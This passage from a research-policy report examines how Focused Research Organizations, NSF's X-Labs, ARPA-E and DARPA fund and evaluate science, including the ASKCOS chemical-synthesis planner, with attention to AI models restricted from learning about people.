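Adaptable goals make it harder for outsiders to judge progress. A start-up can show revenue, users or a recent funding round, but an FRO two years into building an instrument may have none of these. Marblestone has suggested judging FROs over closer to ten years, by the tools they produce and by whether they spin out companies, find partners and lead to lasting initiatives. That seems fair, since new research tools take a long time to spread. But an FRO is not supposed to last ten years, so a donor deciding in the third year whether to fund two more cannot use this test.

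### Release, endings and upkeep

FROs usually release their results as open data, software or laboratory materials. Convergent does not consider a successful demonstration enough, because a tool that nobody adopts will not speed up research. FROs therefore look for users and partners while they are still building. [C]Worthy, which models how the ocean absorbs carbon, works with the established nonprofit CarbonPlan to package and distribute its models. Each FRO also recruits an "impact committee" of outside experts who advise it on getting its tool adopted.

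From the start, Convergent asks each FRO to plan how it will end. There are four main possibilities:

- **Closure.** The team releases what it has made and disbands, or stops early because a go/no-go review has gone badly.
- **Spin-out.** A company takes on the technology and sells products or services based on it.
- **Absorption.** A larger project or public body adopts the tool. A brain-mapping method, for example, could become part of a national effort to map a whole brain.
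- **Continued nonprofit.** A permanent foundation or similar body maintains the tool as a public good.

The first FROs only began to reach this stage in 2025, so there is little evidence yet about which endings work.

Upkeep is a serious weakness of a time-limited organisation. Databases need corrections, software needs updates, and users need someone to answer their questions, but donors who like to fund breakthroughs may be less interested in paying for maintenance. If a dataset costs $1 million a year to maintain, an endowment that pays out 4% a year would need $25 million to cover it, about as much as a small FRO spends in its whole life.

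Convergent replies that planning the transition early gives a team years to find a permanent home for its tool. This is better than waiting until the money runs out, but the team may still find no one to pay for the tool. A finished dataset can survive the FRO's closure fairly well if a university or public archive agrees to host it. An AI model needs more upkeep because it becomes outdated as measurements improve, and whoever retrains it decides what data to add. An FRO that restricted its model through training would need a successor willing to keep the restriction.

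### Donors and careers

FROs depend heavily on philanthropy. Convergent lists 37 supporters, mostly foundations and wealthy individuals but also ARPA-E and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The list does not give amounts, so a few large donors could account for most of the money. An FRO that runs short of money halfway through a project usually has no revenue to make up the difference, and Marblestone and Gamick say that raising money at that point is especially difficult. They try to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start, preferably from several funders. The format also depends on Convergent, which in 2025 knew of no other organisation dedicated to creating FROs.

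Careers were another early worry, because an FRO offers neither academic tenure nor company shares. Convergent says it has still hired well, including former heads of academic departments and people who helped found major corporate research laboratories. It finds it harder to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid positions, which matters a good deal for an FRO that needs experienced AI engineers.

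This answers the worry about recruitment better than the worry about what happens to staff when an FRO closes. A department head can probably find another job, but a junior scientist who has spent five years on shared infrastructure, with few papers as lead author, may find it harder to return to a university. Few FROs have reached the end of their term, so nobody yet knows how their staff will fare.

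Public money could make FROs less dependent on donors, and governments have begun to provide some. Besides ARIA's two awards, the UK government's Research Ventures Catalyst programme has given initial support to Bind Research, an FRO that studies proteins without a fixed shape. But FROs can also become dependent on a government funder. Meridial and Echo Labs both launched on awards from ARIA alone, so a change in ARIA's priorities could affect them as much as losing a major donor would.

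### The US government's version

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds university research through grants, runs X-Labs, the largest government programme based on similar ideas. The original FRO proposal was aimed at federal agencies, but one of its proponents recalls in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that the agencies were not ready to try it until philanthropy had answered some basic questions.

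The name "X-Labs" comes from Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) reported that in August 2025 Watney proposed 25 independent X-Labs to work on AI for science, each with $10–50 million a year for seven years. The plan would have cost between $1.75 billion and $8.75 billion. It included awards for projects that resemble FROs and separate awards for organisations that, like Convergent, would find, launch and oversee them.

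*How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, from the think tank IFP, argues that important scientific AI has often come from outside the ordinary grant system. It cites AlphaFold from DeepMind, the materials model GNoME from Google, and the genome model Evo 2 from the philanthropically funded Arc Institute. These are good examples of what large, stable teams can do, but two of the three come from a very rich company, so they provide little evidence about whether a new nonprofit on a fixed budget could do the same.

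In May 2026 NSF announced $1.5 billion for X-Labs over the next decade, which is less than the cheapest version of Watney's plan. According to *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), Adam Russell, who runs the programme, previously worked at DARPA and ARPA-H. The programme combines the single full-time team of an FRO with the formal reviews of an ARPA programme.

| Phase | Length | Maximum award | What the team does |
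|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | About nine months | $1.5 million in total | Plans its research, budget, legal structure and milestones |
| Phase 1 | 24–36 months | $50 million a year | Hires a mostly full-time staff and builds the technology |
| Phase 2 | Varies | Not fixed in advance | Refines the technology or spins off new ventures |

A go/no-go review separates each phase from the next. An X-Lab funded at the upper limit in Phase 1 could receive as much in one year as a large FRO receives in its lifetime. Few teams are likely to get that much. In December 2025 NSF planned to choose one or two teams per topic for Phase 1, and it has since announced five topics. Ten teams at $50 million a year would use up the whole $1.5 billion in three years.

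X-Labs differ from FROs in more than their public funding. They do not have to be nonprofits, and NSF wants them to go beyond papers and datasets and produce "commercially viable platforms" that private investors will then scale up. An open dataset can be an FRO's main product, but an X-Lab that made one would normally have to show what technology it led to.

NSF also pays differently. Under its general solicitation, it will pay for a milestone only after accepting that the team has completed it. Quarterly reports bring in some steady income, but most of the money in Phase 1 depends on technical results with measurable criteria. For example, a team might expect $20 million in a year, with $5 million for reports and $5 million for each of three technical milestones. If it misses one milestone, it loses a quarter of its income just when it needs to do more work.

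This revives the problem that led Convergent away from DARPA-style milestones. NSF has softened it by letting teams ask to renegotiate milestones as technology changes, and by not requiring them to meet every milestone to be competitive for Phase 2. A lot will depend on how readily NSF agrees to changes.

Independence is the other main condition. By Phase 1, a team should control its own spending, hiring, research direction and intellectual property without approval from a parent institution, and should be able to make decisions in "days not weeks". A university can host a team during Phase 0, but the team would then have to become largely independent. Key staff must work full-time, though NSF has said it could reimburse an existing employer for their salaries. That could make the career risk smaller than at an FRO, because some researchers would have a job to return to.

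### Unwritten rules and no awards yet

The programme opened before NSF had settled all its rules. In July 2026 the trade publication R&D World reported that proposals on quantum systems were due within weeks, although NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing Phase 1 teams. Officials could not say how much of its budget a team could spend on laboratory facilities, and they largely left teams to propose how to handle intellectual property. NSF had also just amended its test of independence, and an official said a team could meet every listed factor and still fail for an unlisted reason.

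NSF partly addressed this in the solicitation. It said that the Phase 1 criteria would resemble those for the oral stage of the Phase 0 competition, which weigh the team and its mission about equally, so applicants had a fair idea of how NSF would judge them. The winning teams would receive the exact criteria by the start of Phase 0. The uncertainty about independence is harder to dismiss, because a scientist might have to leave a university post to meet a condition that NSF had not fully defined.

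NSF originally expected to choose the first X-Labs teams in the first half of 2026. In early December, NSF's page for the programme listed no awards, although Phase 0 was due to start that month for the first topics. If it starts on time, the first go/no-go reviews will begin around mid-2027. A government is therefore willing to try the approach, but it is too early to tell whether it works.

### What the five topics allow

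The five topics for 2026 differ in how well they would suit restricted scientific AI.

| Topic | Opened | What teams might build | Would an AI system need to model people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging | May | Scientific instruments, including quantum sensors and AI-driven imaging | Rarely |
| Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics | May | Components that carry information between quantum devices | No |
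| Super Intelligence for Physical Systems | September | Robots, sensors and control systems that learn in the physical world | Often |
| From Sequence to Function | October | Proteins, genomes and synthetic cells with predictable functions | Rarely |
| Computation at the Limit of Physics | November | Much more energy-efficient computers | No |

"From Sequence to Function" is the closest match. AI can now predict the static structure of many proteins, but researchers still know much less about how proteins move and what they do. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, suitable projects include models that predict how proteins interact with other molecules, new ways to collect training data for them, molecular motors made of protein, and synthetic cells whose behaviour engineers can control. A model for any of these could learn from sequences, structures and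 laboratory measurements, without information about what people think or want. Teams must also explain how they will handle biosecurity risks.

"Super Intelligence for Physical Systems", which NSF first announced as "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems", has a very different scope. It covers human-robot interfaces and training data that prepare machines to interact with people, with possible applications in healthcare, emergency response and national defence. A robot that adapts to the person beside it has to predict what that person will do, so it needs the kind of model of human behaviour that restricted scientific AI leaves out. Some projects under this topic, such as better sensors for industrial simulations, could work without one.

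The instrumentation topic mentions AI-driven imaging, but NSF excludes software that is not part of a practical instrument, so a team with only an AI model would have to apply elsewhere.

The X-Labs programme will not support technologies that already attract substantial commercial investment, which should favour specialised scientific systems over general-purpose ones. But the solicitation sets no limits on training data, so a protein-design team could start with a general-purpose model and restrict only how it is used. Teams propose their own milestones, so a team that wanted to restrict what its model learns from could include a data audit.

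## How well have ARPA-style agencies performed?

Most of the quantitative evidence on ARPA-style agencies comes from ARPA-E, which let researchers analyse its internal records. This evidence suggests that ARPA-E's projects are unusually inventive, and that its directors' freedom to overrule reviewers has done no obvious harm. It does not show whether the agency has transformed energy technology, which Congress created it to do.

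### Why success is hard to measure

DARPA's reputation rests on a few very large successes, such as the internet and GPS. They show that such an agency can help produce something important, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because people singled them out after they had succeeded. A fair test would also count the programmes that failed, which outsiders have rarely been able to do. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever had access to DARPA's internal archives.

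The returns to research are also very uneven, so one success can justify many failures. Suppose one project in a thousand transforms its field. An agency that completes 440 projects, the number in ARPA-E's early records, would have a 64% chance of producing no such success (0.999⁴⁴⁰). An agency with twice that success rate would still have a 41% chance of producing none. An evaluator who saw 440 projects and no transformation would have little idea which of the two agencies had run them.

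Large successes can also take decades to become visible. The National Academies compared how much information various technologies could store per dollar. Magnetic tape and magnetic disks took more than 40 years to overtake printed paper, and in the mid-1980s tape seemed to have stalled. Punch cards improved for a while but never caught up. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency that aims for this kind of change.

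Evaluators have therefore counted earlier results, mainly papers, patents and private investment. Anna Goldstein, an energy innovation researcher, wrote or co-wrote most of these evaluations, including the analysis behind the National Academies' figures. The studies are careful, but they draw on overlapping data, so together they provide less independent evidence than the same number of studies with separate data would.

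### Papers and patents

The National Academies compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other parts of the Department of Energy. The Office of Science funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) mostly makes planned improvements to existing technologies. The comparison left out projects led by national laboratories.

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
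|---|---|---|---|
| Awards that led to at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards that led to at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's lead over the Office of Science in papers disappears after adjusting for award size, project length and recipient type, because ARPA-E gave larger awards for slightly longer projects. Its lead over EERE in papers remains after the same adjustment. ARPA-E's patents also contained more claims than those of either office, and were more likely than EERE's to be cited by later patents.

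ARPA-E concentrates on applications, but its awards have produced scientific papers as well as patents. *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, by Goldstein and Narayanamurti, examined nearly 4,000 awards from 2010 to 2015, mostly to businesses and universities. The working-paper version reports that an ARPA-E award had at least five times the odds of a similar award elsewhere in the department of leading to both a paper and a patent. Few awards of any kind lead to both, so five times the odds is close to five times the chance.

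These comparisons cannot show that ARPA-E's methods caused the difference. The three offices have different missions, and an agency that looks for new devices will attract more patentable ideas than one that funds basic physics. ARPA-E also celebrates patents, which gives its teams a reason to file them. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee that called for the agency's creation, distrusts patent counts. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020), he says that some researchers file four or five patents where one would do, while some large companies avoid patents because they reveal what the company is working on.

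A programme can do well on such early measures even when a rival technology makes more progress towards its goal, as happened with ARPA-E's GRIDS. Every GRIDS project led to a paper, a patent or some sign of market interest, and the National Academies considered the programme one of ARPA-E's most productive at forming companies and attracting further funding. But the industry has since approached the GRIDS cost target largely with lithium-ion batteries, and GRIDS had backed alternatives to them.

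### Overruling the reviewers

ARPA-E's directors do not have to follow reviewers' scores, so researchers can test whether the directors' choices turn out worse than selection by score. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. For each programme, it identifies which proposals would have won if the agency had funded the same number strictly by average score. A programme on batteries for electric vehicles, for instance, received 74 proposals and funded nine, so the cut-off was the ninth-highest score.

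They then followed 165 finished projects that had received $393 million in total. Of these, 55% had scored below the cut-off, slightly more than in an earlier National Academies analysis. Directors still took the reviews into account, since about 69% of the projects would have fallen below the cut-off if selection had been unrelated to the scores.

Directors particularly liked proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and a bad score from another reviewer did little to deter them. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others in the same programme with the same average score. Few reviewers used the word, so this finding is less certain.

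The projects below the cut-off did about as well as the others. Overall, 45% of the 165 projects led to a paper, 42% to a patent application and 32% to some market engagement, such as private investment or a new company. After adjustment for programme, award size and type of recipient, the projects below the cut-off were 5.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a paper, 2.6 points more likely to lead to a patent application and 3.1 points more likely to lead to market engagement. None of these differences is statistically significant.

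However, the estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for patent applications runs from roughly 20 percentage points worse to 25 points better. The study therefore cannot rule out a 20-point fall, which would be a serious loss given an overall rate of 42%. In one comparison that did go against the directors, projects with an unusually low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. But the study included 15 such comparisons, so one or two apparent differences could easily be due to chance.

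The larger gap is that nobody can observe what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Suppose that the high-scoring proposals ARPA-E turned down would have led to patent applications 60% of the time. The directors would then have passed over better projects, yet the data on funded projects would look the same. The result also does not show that reviewers' scores are useless. Directors presumably funded only the low-scoring proposals they found most promising, and a low-scoring proposal picked at random might do much worse.

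Discretion does not always work well in other settings. The National Academies cite a hiring study in which employees chosen by managers despite low test scores left their jobs sooner than those who scored higher. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies, although the paper's cautious wording gives little sign of bias. Overall, directors' discretion seems to have let ARPA-E fund more disputed ideas without any large, visible drop in early results.

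### Changing projects partway through

ARPA-E's supporters also credit its active management, in which directors can end a project, shrink it or extend it. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to study these changes. Directors changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce papers, patents or other early results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut.

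Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management limits the damage from risky projects. The lower output of the cut projects fits that view, since directors may have cut projects that were going to fail anyway. But the cuts could also have reduced output, because a team that loses a year may never finish the experiment it planned to publish. An agency could separate the two explanations by cutting a random half of its struggling projects and comparing them with the rest.

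ARPA-E's weaker response to strong performance is a little surprising for an agency that hopes for a few very large successes. If one project in a hundred will be worth more than all the others combined, finding it and giving it more money matters far more than cutting back the weakest. ARPA-E can reasonably answer that its job is to take a technology to the point where others will invest, but this works only if such investors exist.

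### What happened to the start-ups

Companies are a harder test than papers and patents because they have to persuade investors and customers. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with other American clean-technology companies of similar age. The full sample of 1,287 companies included some that ARPA-E had rejected and some that EERE had funded.

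The ARPA-E companies patented at about twice the rate of similar companies over the next few years, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. This estimate comes from a smaller group of 238 companies, matched by sector, age and whether they already had patents or venture capital. Rejected applicants and companies with EERE money did not show the same advantage, so applying to ARPA-E or receiving public money does not explain it.

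Business results were less impressive. The study found no clear difference between the ARPA-E companies and similar start-ups in survival, venture capital raised, or how often they were acquired or went public. In the matched group, the ARPA-E companies raised about 1.9 times as much venture capital, but the margin of error ran from 0.7 to 5.1 times. This is weak evidence that the program made no difference, because a study with only 25 companies could miss even a doubling.

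Compared with rejected applicants, however, ARPA-E's companies did significantly better. The rejected applicants raised venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of other start-ups. One explanation is that companies apply to ARPA-E when their plans are too risky or expensive for private investors, and that the award lets the winners catch up with other start-ups. Another is that directors picked the stronger applicants, which would have done better anyway.

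Goldstein and colleagues lean somewhat towards the first explanation. They point out that ARPA-E had publicly encouraged the rejected companies in their sample, which suggests these were good applicants, and that their analysis adjusted for earlier patents and funding. But 56% of the winners had raised venture capital before their award, compared with 18% of the rejected companies. This large gap suggests the winners may also have been stronger in ways not recorded in the data. The rejected companies had also agreed to let ARPA-E list their projects publicly to help them find partners, which a company with plenty of money would have had less reason to do.

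ARPA-E objected that the study left out companies that grew out of its university projects. Its leading example was QuantumScape, a battery company that came from research at Stanford and was about to go public at a valuation of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that the study included only companies that already existed at the time of the award, so that it could compare like with like.

The National Academies found that all 20 companies formed after ARPA-E funding had come from universities, so the study left out an important route to market. But adding QuantumScape to ARPA-E's side alone would be unfair, because other funders also support university research that leads to companies. A better study would track university projects backed by several funders and count the companies each group produced.

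David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme director, proposed judging the agency by its biggest winners instead. Physics Today reported his calculation that three companies backed by ARPA-E were together worth $8.5 billion, about 2.5 times the agency's total spending. This approach suits an agency that depends on rare successes. But it credits ARPA-E with the companies' entire value, although private investors also paid for their growth, and it does not account for whether they would have succeeded without the agency. Danielson's investment firm owned a stake in QuantumScape.

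A newer National Academies review gives larger totals. According to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, ARPA-E has provided more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, which have led to at least 173 companies. Those companies have raised another $15.2 billion from private investors, or about $3.60 for each dollar ARPA-E spent. This shows that investors take the technologies seriously, but the total has no comparison group, and the investment is also part of the cost of developing the technologies. In 2017, the National Academies judged that the data then available did not allow a full comparison of costs and benefits.

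ARPA-E's founding director, Arun Majumdar, argues that the agency was never meant to build businesses and that other policies have to create demand for clean technology. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means a programme can meet its technical goals and still have little effect. In ARPA-E's programme on new semiconductors for power electronics, for example, the National Academies praised the choice of projects but noted that almost no big manufacturers were taking part. A company that could turn a good prototype into a product might need another two to five years of funding after the ARPA-E project ended.

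### Drawing researchers into a neglected field

An agency can also change what scientists work on. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared the publications of scientists who won grants with those of similar scientists who did not. After winning a grant, scientists shifted their work toward the grant's topic more than the comparison group did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, which tries to bring new people into clean energy, and smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls.

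This may be the most encouraging result for restricted scientific AI, since a funder would need to persuade AI researchers to work on an approach that the leading companies have little reason to pursue. The result does not fully establish that funding causes scientists to move to a new topic, because those who apply for a grant may already have decided to move. But they usually need money to do it, so the funding probably contributes.

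### ARPA-H and ARIA

The evidence on ARPA-H and ARIA is much more recent. ARPA-H and the law that created ARIA both date from 2022. The National Academies began assessing ARPA-E when the agency had been operating for six years, and still thought it too early to judge whether it had transformed any industries. ARPA-E projects took an average of four years to produce a patent. On the same timetable, a project that ARPA-H or ARIA funded in 2024 would produce one in about 2028.

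An official audit at this stage can usefully check how an agency hires, spends and chooses projects, but it can provide very little evidence of whether the projects were worth funding. Medical research may take even longer than energy research to produce results, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials. Some of ARIA's software work could produce results sooner.

Later evaluations will depend on what the agencies record now. The studies of ARPA-E were possible because the agency collected outside reviewers' scores for every full proposal and kept quarterly ratings of each project. DARPA does not use outside peer review, so even a researcher with full access to its archives would not have such scores. ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law, so researchers could also lack the data they need unless the agency chooses to keep data on rejected proposals and share them.

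### Missed milestones and political cuts

A project can end early without having failed. ARPA-E's early records include 25 projects that ended early. Of these, 22 had a red rating in their final quarter, and the most common reason for stopping was missed milestones, so these were mostly technical decisions. A government that cancelled projects because it disliked their subject would presumably also stop some with green ratings. An evaluator who counted both kinds of cancellation as failures would blame the agency's judgement for the government's decisions.

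Politicians have threatened ARPA-E for much of its history. President Trump repeatedly proposed eliminating it during his first term, but Congress raised its budget instead, to $425 million in fiscal 2020. In fiscal 2026, however, its budget fell by 24%, and the administration has asked for a deeper cut in 2027. ARPA-H has so far kept its full budget despite similar requests for cuts.

ARPA-E protects its projects from budget cuts by setting aside the full cost of each one at the start, often three years of funding. Suppose an agency has $30 million a year and funds three-year projects that cost $1 million a year each. By setting aside $3 million per project, it can start ten projects every year. If Congress gives it nothing for a year, the 20 projects already partway through can continue, and the agency loses only the ten it would have started. If it had paid for one year at a time, those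 20 projects would also have lost their funding.

This protects a project against budget cuts, but not against a government cancelling the award. It also makes the effects of budget cuts hard to see, because they appear mainly as programmes that never open, which studies of finished projects don't include.

DARPA has less need for such precautions because its budget is far larger and rarely in doubt. It can pay for projects year by year and still support a technology for decades. It funded alternatives to standard silicon chips for many years before industry became interested. The National Academies concluded that ARPA-E could not plan on that scale because its budget was too small and too uncertain.

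Political pressure can harm an agency even when its funding continues. In 2017 the National Academies found that ARPA-E was "not failing and is not in need of reform", but warned that pressure to show quick successes could harm its long-term mission, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*. An agency that has to defend its existence every year has a reason to prefer projects that will produce something to announce.

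### From energy research to AI

None of these studies tests whether an ARPA-style agency is good at building AI. Their data come mostly from energy projects, many of them involving hardware such as batteries and semiconductors, which needs expensive factories and demonstrations before anyone can sell it. A scientific AI model can reach its users much more cheaply, so the funding gap that held back ARPA-E's start-ups might matter less. But an energy technology can still be useful after ten years of development, whereas an AI model may be out of date long before then.

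The usual measures also fit AI poorly. A team that released an excellent open dataset of chemical measurements might file no patents, form no company and attract no investors. It would fail on most measures except papers, even if other developers depended on its work. None of the measures shows whether a model has stayed free of information about people.

One AI programme could not settle the question with a conventional experiment either. Suppose an agency chose at random which borderline proposals to fund, and funding raised a team's chance of success from 40% to 50%. The agency would need nearly 400 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 teams in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 40% to 80%.

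Evaluators can assess AI models faster than energy technologies because they can test many models on the same unseen problems within days. An agency could therefore compare its teams' models directly, without waiting for patents or sales. To learn whether its methods had helped, it would also need to run the same tests on models from ordinary grants, national laboratories and companies, and account for how much each model had cost.

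## What scientific AI have these institutions produced?

ARPA-style agencies and FROs have mostly produced specialised scientific tools, along with data and instruments that others can use to build such tools. The best-documented success is software that plans how to make chemicals. It began in a DARPA programme, and a group of companies now pays for its development. DARPA's largest attempt at something broader, in the 1980s, fell well short of its goal, but it produced several narrower tools.

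### The Strategic Computing Initiative

From 1983 to 1993, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative tried to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. It cost just over $1 billion, according to Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before the historians had finished, and never gave them full access to its records. Their judgement is therefore fairly independent, though their evidence has gaps.

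Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing office, drew the plan as a pyramid. Shared infrastructure, such as a service that made experimental chips for researchers, formed the base. Faster chips, new computer designs and AI software came above it, with machine intelligence at the top. Kahn expected advances in each layer to make the next one possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought a general "technology base" would not win support in Washington, so the plan also promised three military products: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-planning software for the Navy.

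DARPA never integrated the layers. Much of the AI work went into expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA wanted a general-purpose core that could support expert systems on many subjects, but programmers still had to build each system for its own task. Computer vision could not reliably turn millions of data points into a coherent picture, and DARPA cancelled the driverless vehicle. New computers with many processors working in parallel were much faster, but they were hard to program, and most AI software of the time had to run its steps in sequence.

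Changes of leadership made it harder to connect the parts of DARPA's Strategic Computing program. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, and DARPA tried at least eight management schemes over the decade. The parts depended on each other, so when a new manager reordered the priorities of one, another could end up without the technology it needed. ARPA-E's projects seem to have continued well through changes of director, but each of them could succeed independently.

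The Pilot's Associate shows how much a project with a well-defined application could achieve. It combined five expert systems covering mission planning, the aircraft's condition, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft, and both companies were willing to pay half the development costs because they hoped to win a larger fighter contract.

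In March 1988, Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised on evasive action in a simulated cockpit. But it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The project did not count this as a failure because its planners expected much faster computers within a few years. A second demonstration followed in 1989, but the project ended before the system was ready for combat aircraft.

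Several narrower results lasted longer. Roland and Shiman judged that speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. By 1987, a system at Carnegie Mellon University could recognise 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy. The Navy received two expert systems for planning and analysis. Carnegie Mellon continued its research on driverless vehicles after DARPA cancelled the Army's.

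The most celebrated result is DART, a program for planning military transport. Its supporters say it helped the United States enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI. This claim is hard to check because it depends on what delays and mistakes the military would have suffered without DART.

The parallel computers had a more mixed record. DARPA helped show that they could work, but one of its favoured manufacturers, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. About 90% of the company's machines had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors, according to *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology. Alic found few civilian spin-offs but thought it misleading to call the whole programme a failure, because its aims were so varied and military technology takes so long to reach the field.

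DARPA never publicly assessed Strategic Computing. In the late 1980s the agency shifted its computing research towards fast numerical calculation for science, and the programme ended quietly in June 1993. Roland and Shiman argue that Congress should require a review after any project on this scale. Without one, an agency can promise machine intelligence, deliver faster computers instead and call the project a success.

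Strategic Computing worked on speech, language and military decisions, which all involve people, so it was not an attempt at restricted scientific AI. Its failure was also partly due to the methods and computers of the 1980s, which makes it weak evidence against a broad scientific AI today. Its lesson about management is more durable. DARPA made the most progress where a team could build a useful tool without waiting for the programme's other technologies. Expert systems and vision, which had looked most promising, were the greatest disappointments. A funder that made a whole programme depend on its favourite approach would be taking a similar risk.

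### Software that plans chemical syntheses

DARPA's later work on chemistry had a much narrower aim. Chemists usually plan a synthesis backwards. They start with the molecule they want, look for a reaction that would make it from simpler molecules, and repeat until they reach ingredients they can buy. A trained chemist can spend weeks or months developing a route to one molecule, according to DARPA's *Make-It* (2020).

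DARPA started the Make-It programme in 2015 to automate the planning and laboratory work involved in making chemicals. The research institute SRI International built a machine that can produce chemicals in gram quantities. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a robotic system and ASKCOS, the planning software that guides it.

The MIT team found that the existing data on chemical reactions were insufficient and unreliable. Software that learns only from reactions that worked has trouble recognising ones that will fail, so the team generated examples of failed reactions by computer. Much of the useful information was in the text and figures of papers, and the team adapted language-processing and computer-vision methods to extract it.

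One method in the current version, described in *ASKCOS* (Tu, Choure and colleagues, 2025), uses templates, which are rules for how a particular arrangement of atoms changes during a reaction. The software extracts the templates automatically from databases of published reactions, and a neural network ranks them by how likely they are to produce the target molecule. Each template gives a set of simpler molecules from which the target could be made, and the software then looks for ways to make those.

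The number of possible routes grows very quickly, so ASKCOS has to choose which ones to explore. One of its search methods gives each candidate reaction a priority:

priority = (reaction score × share of ingredients that are for sale) ÷ visits to the reaction + c × √(ln(visits to the molecule) ÷ visits to the reaction)

The first part is higher for reactions that look plausible and lead to ingredients a chemist can buy. The second part is higher for reactions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant *c* sets how much this matters. In an invented example, *c* is 1, the search has visited a molecule five times, and two possible reactions each have half their ingredients for sale. One has a score of 0.6 and four visits, so its priority is about 0.71. The other has a score of only 0.2 but just one visit, so its priority is about 1.37. The search would try the less-visited reaction next,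 in case it leads to a better route.

This calculation does not involve what a chemist believes or wants to hear, which makes ASKCOS a good example of a tool restricted by training. Some of its models use the transformer design behind today's chatbots, but they are trained on strings of symbols that represent molecules. Because the restriction depends on the data, developers can keep it and still use a powerful type of model.

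The data still contain a little information about people. Databases record the reactions that chemists chose to run and publish, so a model may learn which methods are fashionable as well as which ones work. This is a source of scientific bias, but it teaches the model very little about how to deceive anyone.

### How good the planner is, and who uses it

DARPA says the software's predictions match the performance of chemists with doctorates. The published tests are narrower and measure how often the models suggest the ingredients recorded for a known reaction. On a large set of reactions from US patents, the four kinds of model that ASKCOS uses for single steps ranked the recorded ingredients first 33% to 46% of the time and in the top ten 56% to 73% of the time.

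These percentages probably understate how useful the models are, since a molecule can often be made in several ways and only the recorded one counts as correct. But a complete route may need many steps, and a plausible suggestion can still fail in the laboratory. The tests also compare models only with one another, so they cannot show whether the software is as good as a chemist.

Use by outsiders is better evidence of the tool's value. Tu and colleagues report that ASKCOS has helped hundreds of chemists in their daily work and that dozens of companies have used or evaluated it. On its *Software* page, the Coley Group, the MIT laboratory that leads the tool's development, reports more than 35,000 total users and more than 15 companies that have installed it. Both sets of figures come from the developers, and they are compatible if most of the 35,000 users tried the free website only occasionally.

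The stronger evidence is that companies pay for ASKCOS. A consortium that MIT formed with 13 pharmaceutical companies now supports its continued development, and companies can retrain most of its models on their private records. They would have little reason to pay for the software or retrain its models if it did not help their chemists, although membership may bring other benefits, such as contact with MIT researchers.

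The project also took longer than a typical ARPA programme. Development began in 2016, and MIT's part in Make-It ended in 2019. In 2023 the team reorganised the whole software system, with help from two outside companies, to make new models easier to add. The tool has lasted because someone else paid for its upkeep after DARPA funded the risky first stage.

ASKCOS's code and most of its trained models are free to use, but some models were trained on commercial databases that the team cannot share. An outside auditor would find it hard to confirm what a model was trained on without seeing the data. A funder that wanted to verify a restriction would therefore need to secure access for auditors before the team signed agreements with data suppliers.

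A planner that contains no information about people and cannot manipulate its users can still help them make something dangerous. The Army Research Laboratory, for example, has evaluated the MIT software for use in developing energetic materials, which include explosives.

### Designing and testing new molecules

DARPA followed Make-It, which addressed how to make a given molecule, with Accelerated Molecular Discovery, a programme for choosing which molecule to make. *Discovering New Molecules for Military Applications* (2018) announced the programme, whose intended uses included medicines, coatings and specialised fuels. ExecutiveGov reported that the programme manager, Anne Fischer, wanted to cut the time needed to design and test a molecule from several years to a few months or even weeks.

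DARPA planned a closed loop in which software would gather data from databases and papers, predict which new molecules had the right properties, and direct automated experiments to test them. The results would then improve the next round of predictions. DARPA's *Accelerated Molecular Discovery* page marks the programme as complete but gives no measured results, so it does not show whether the teams saved as much time as promised.

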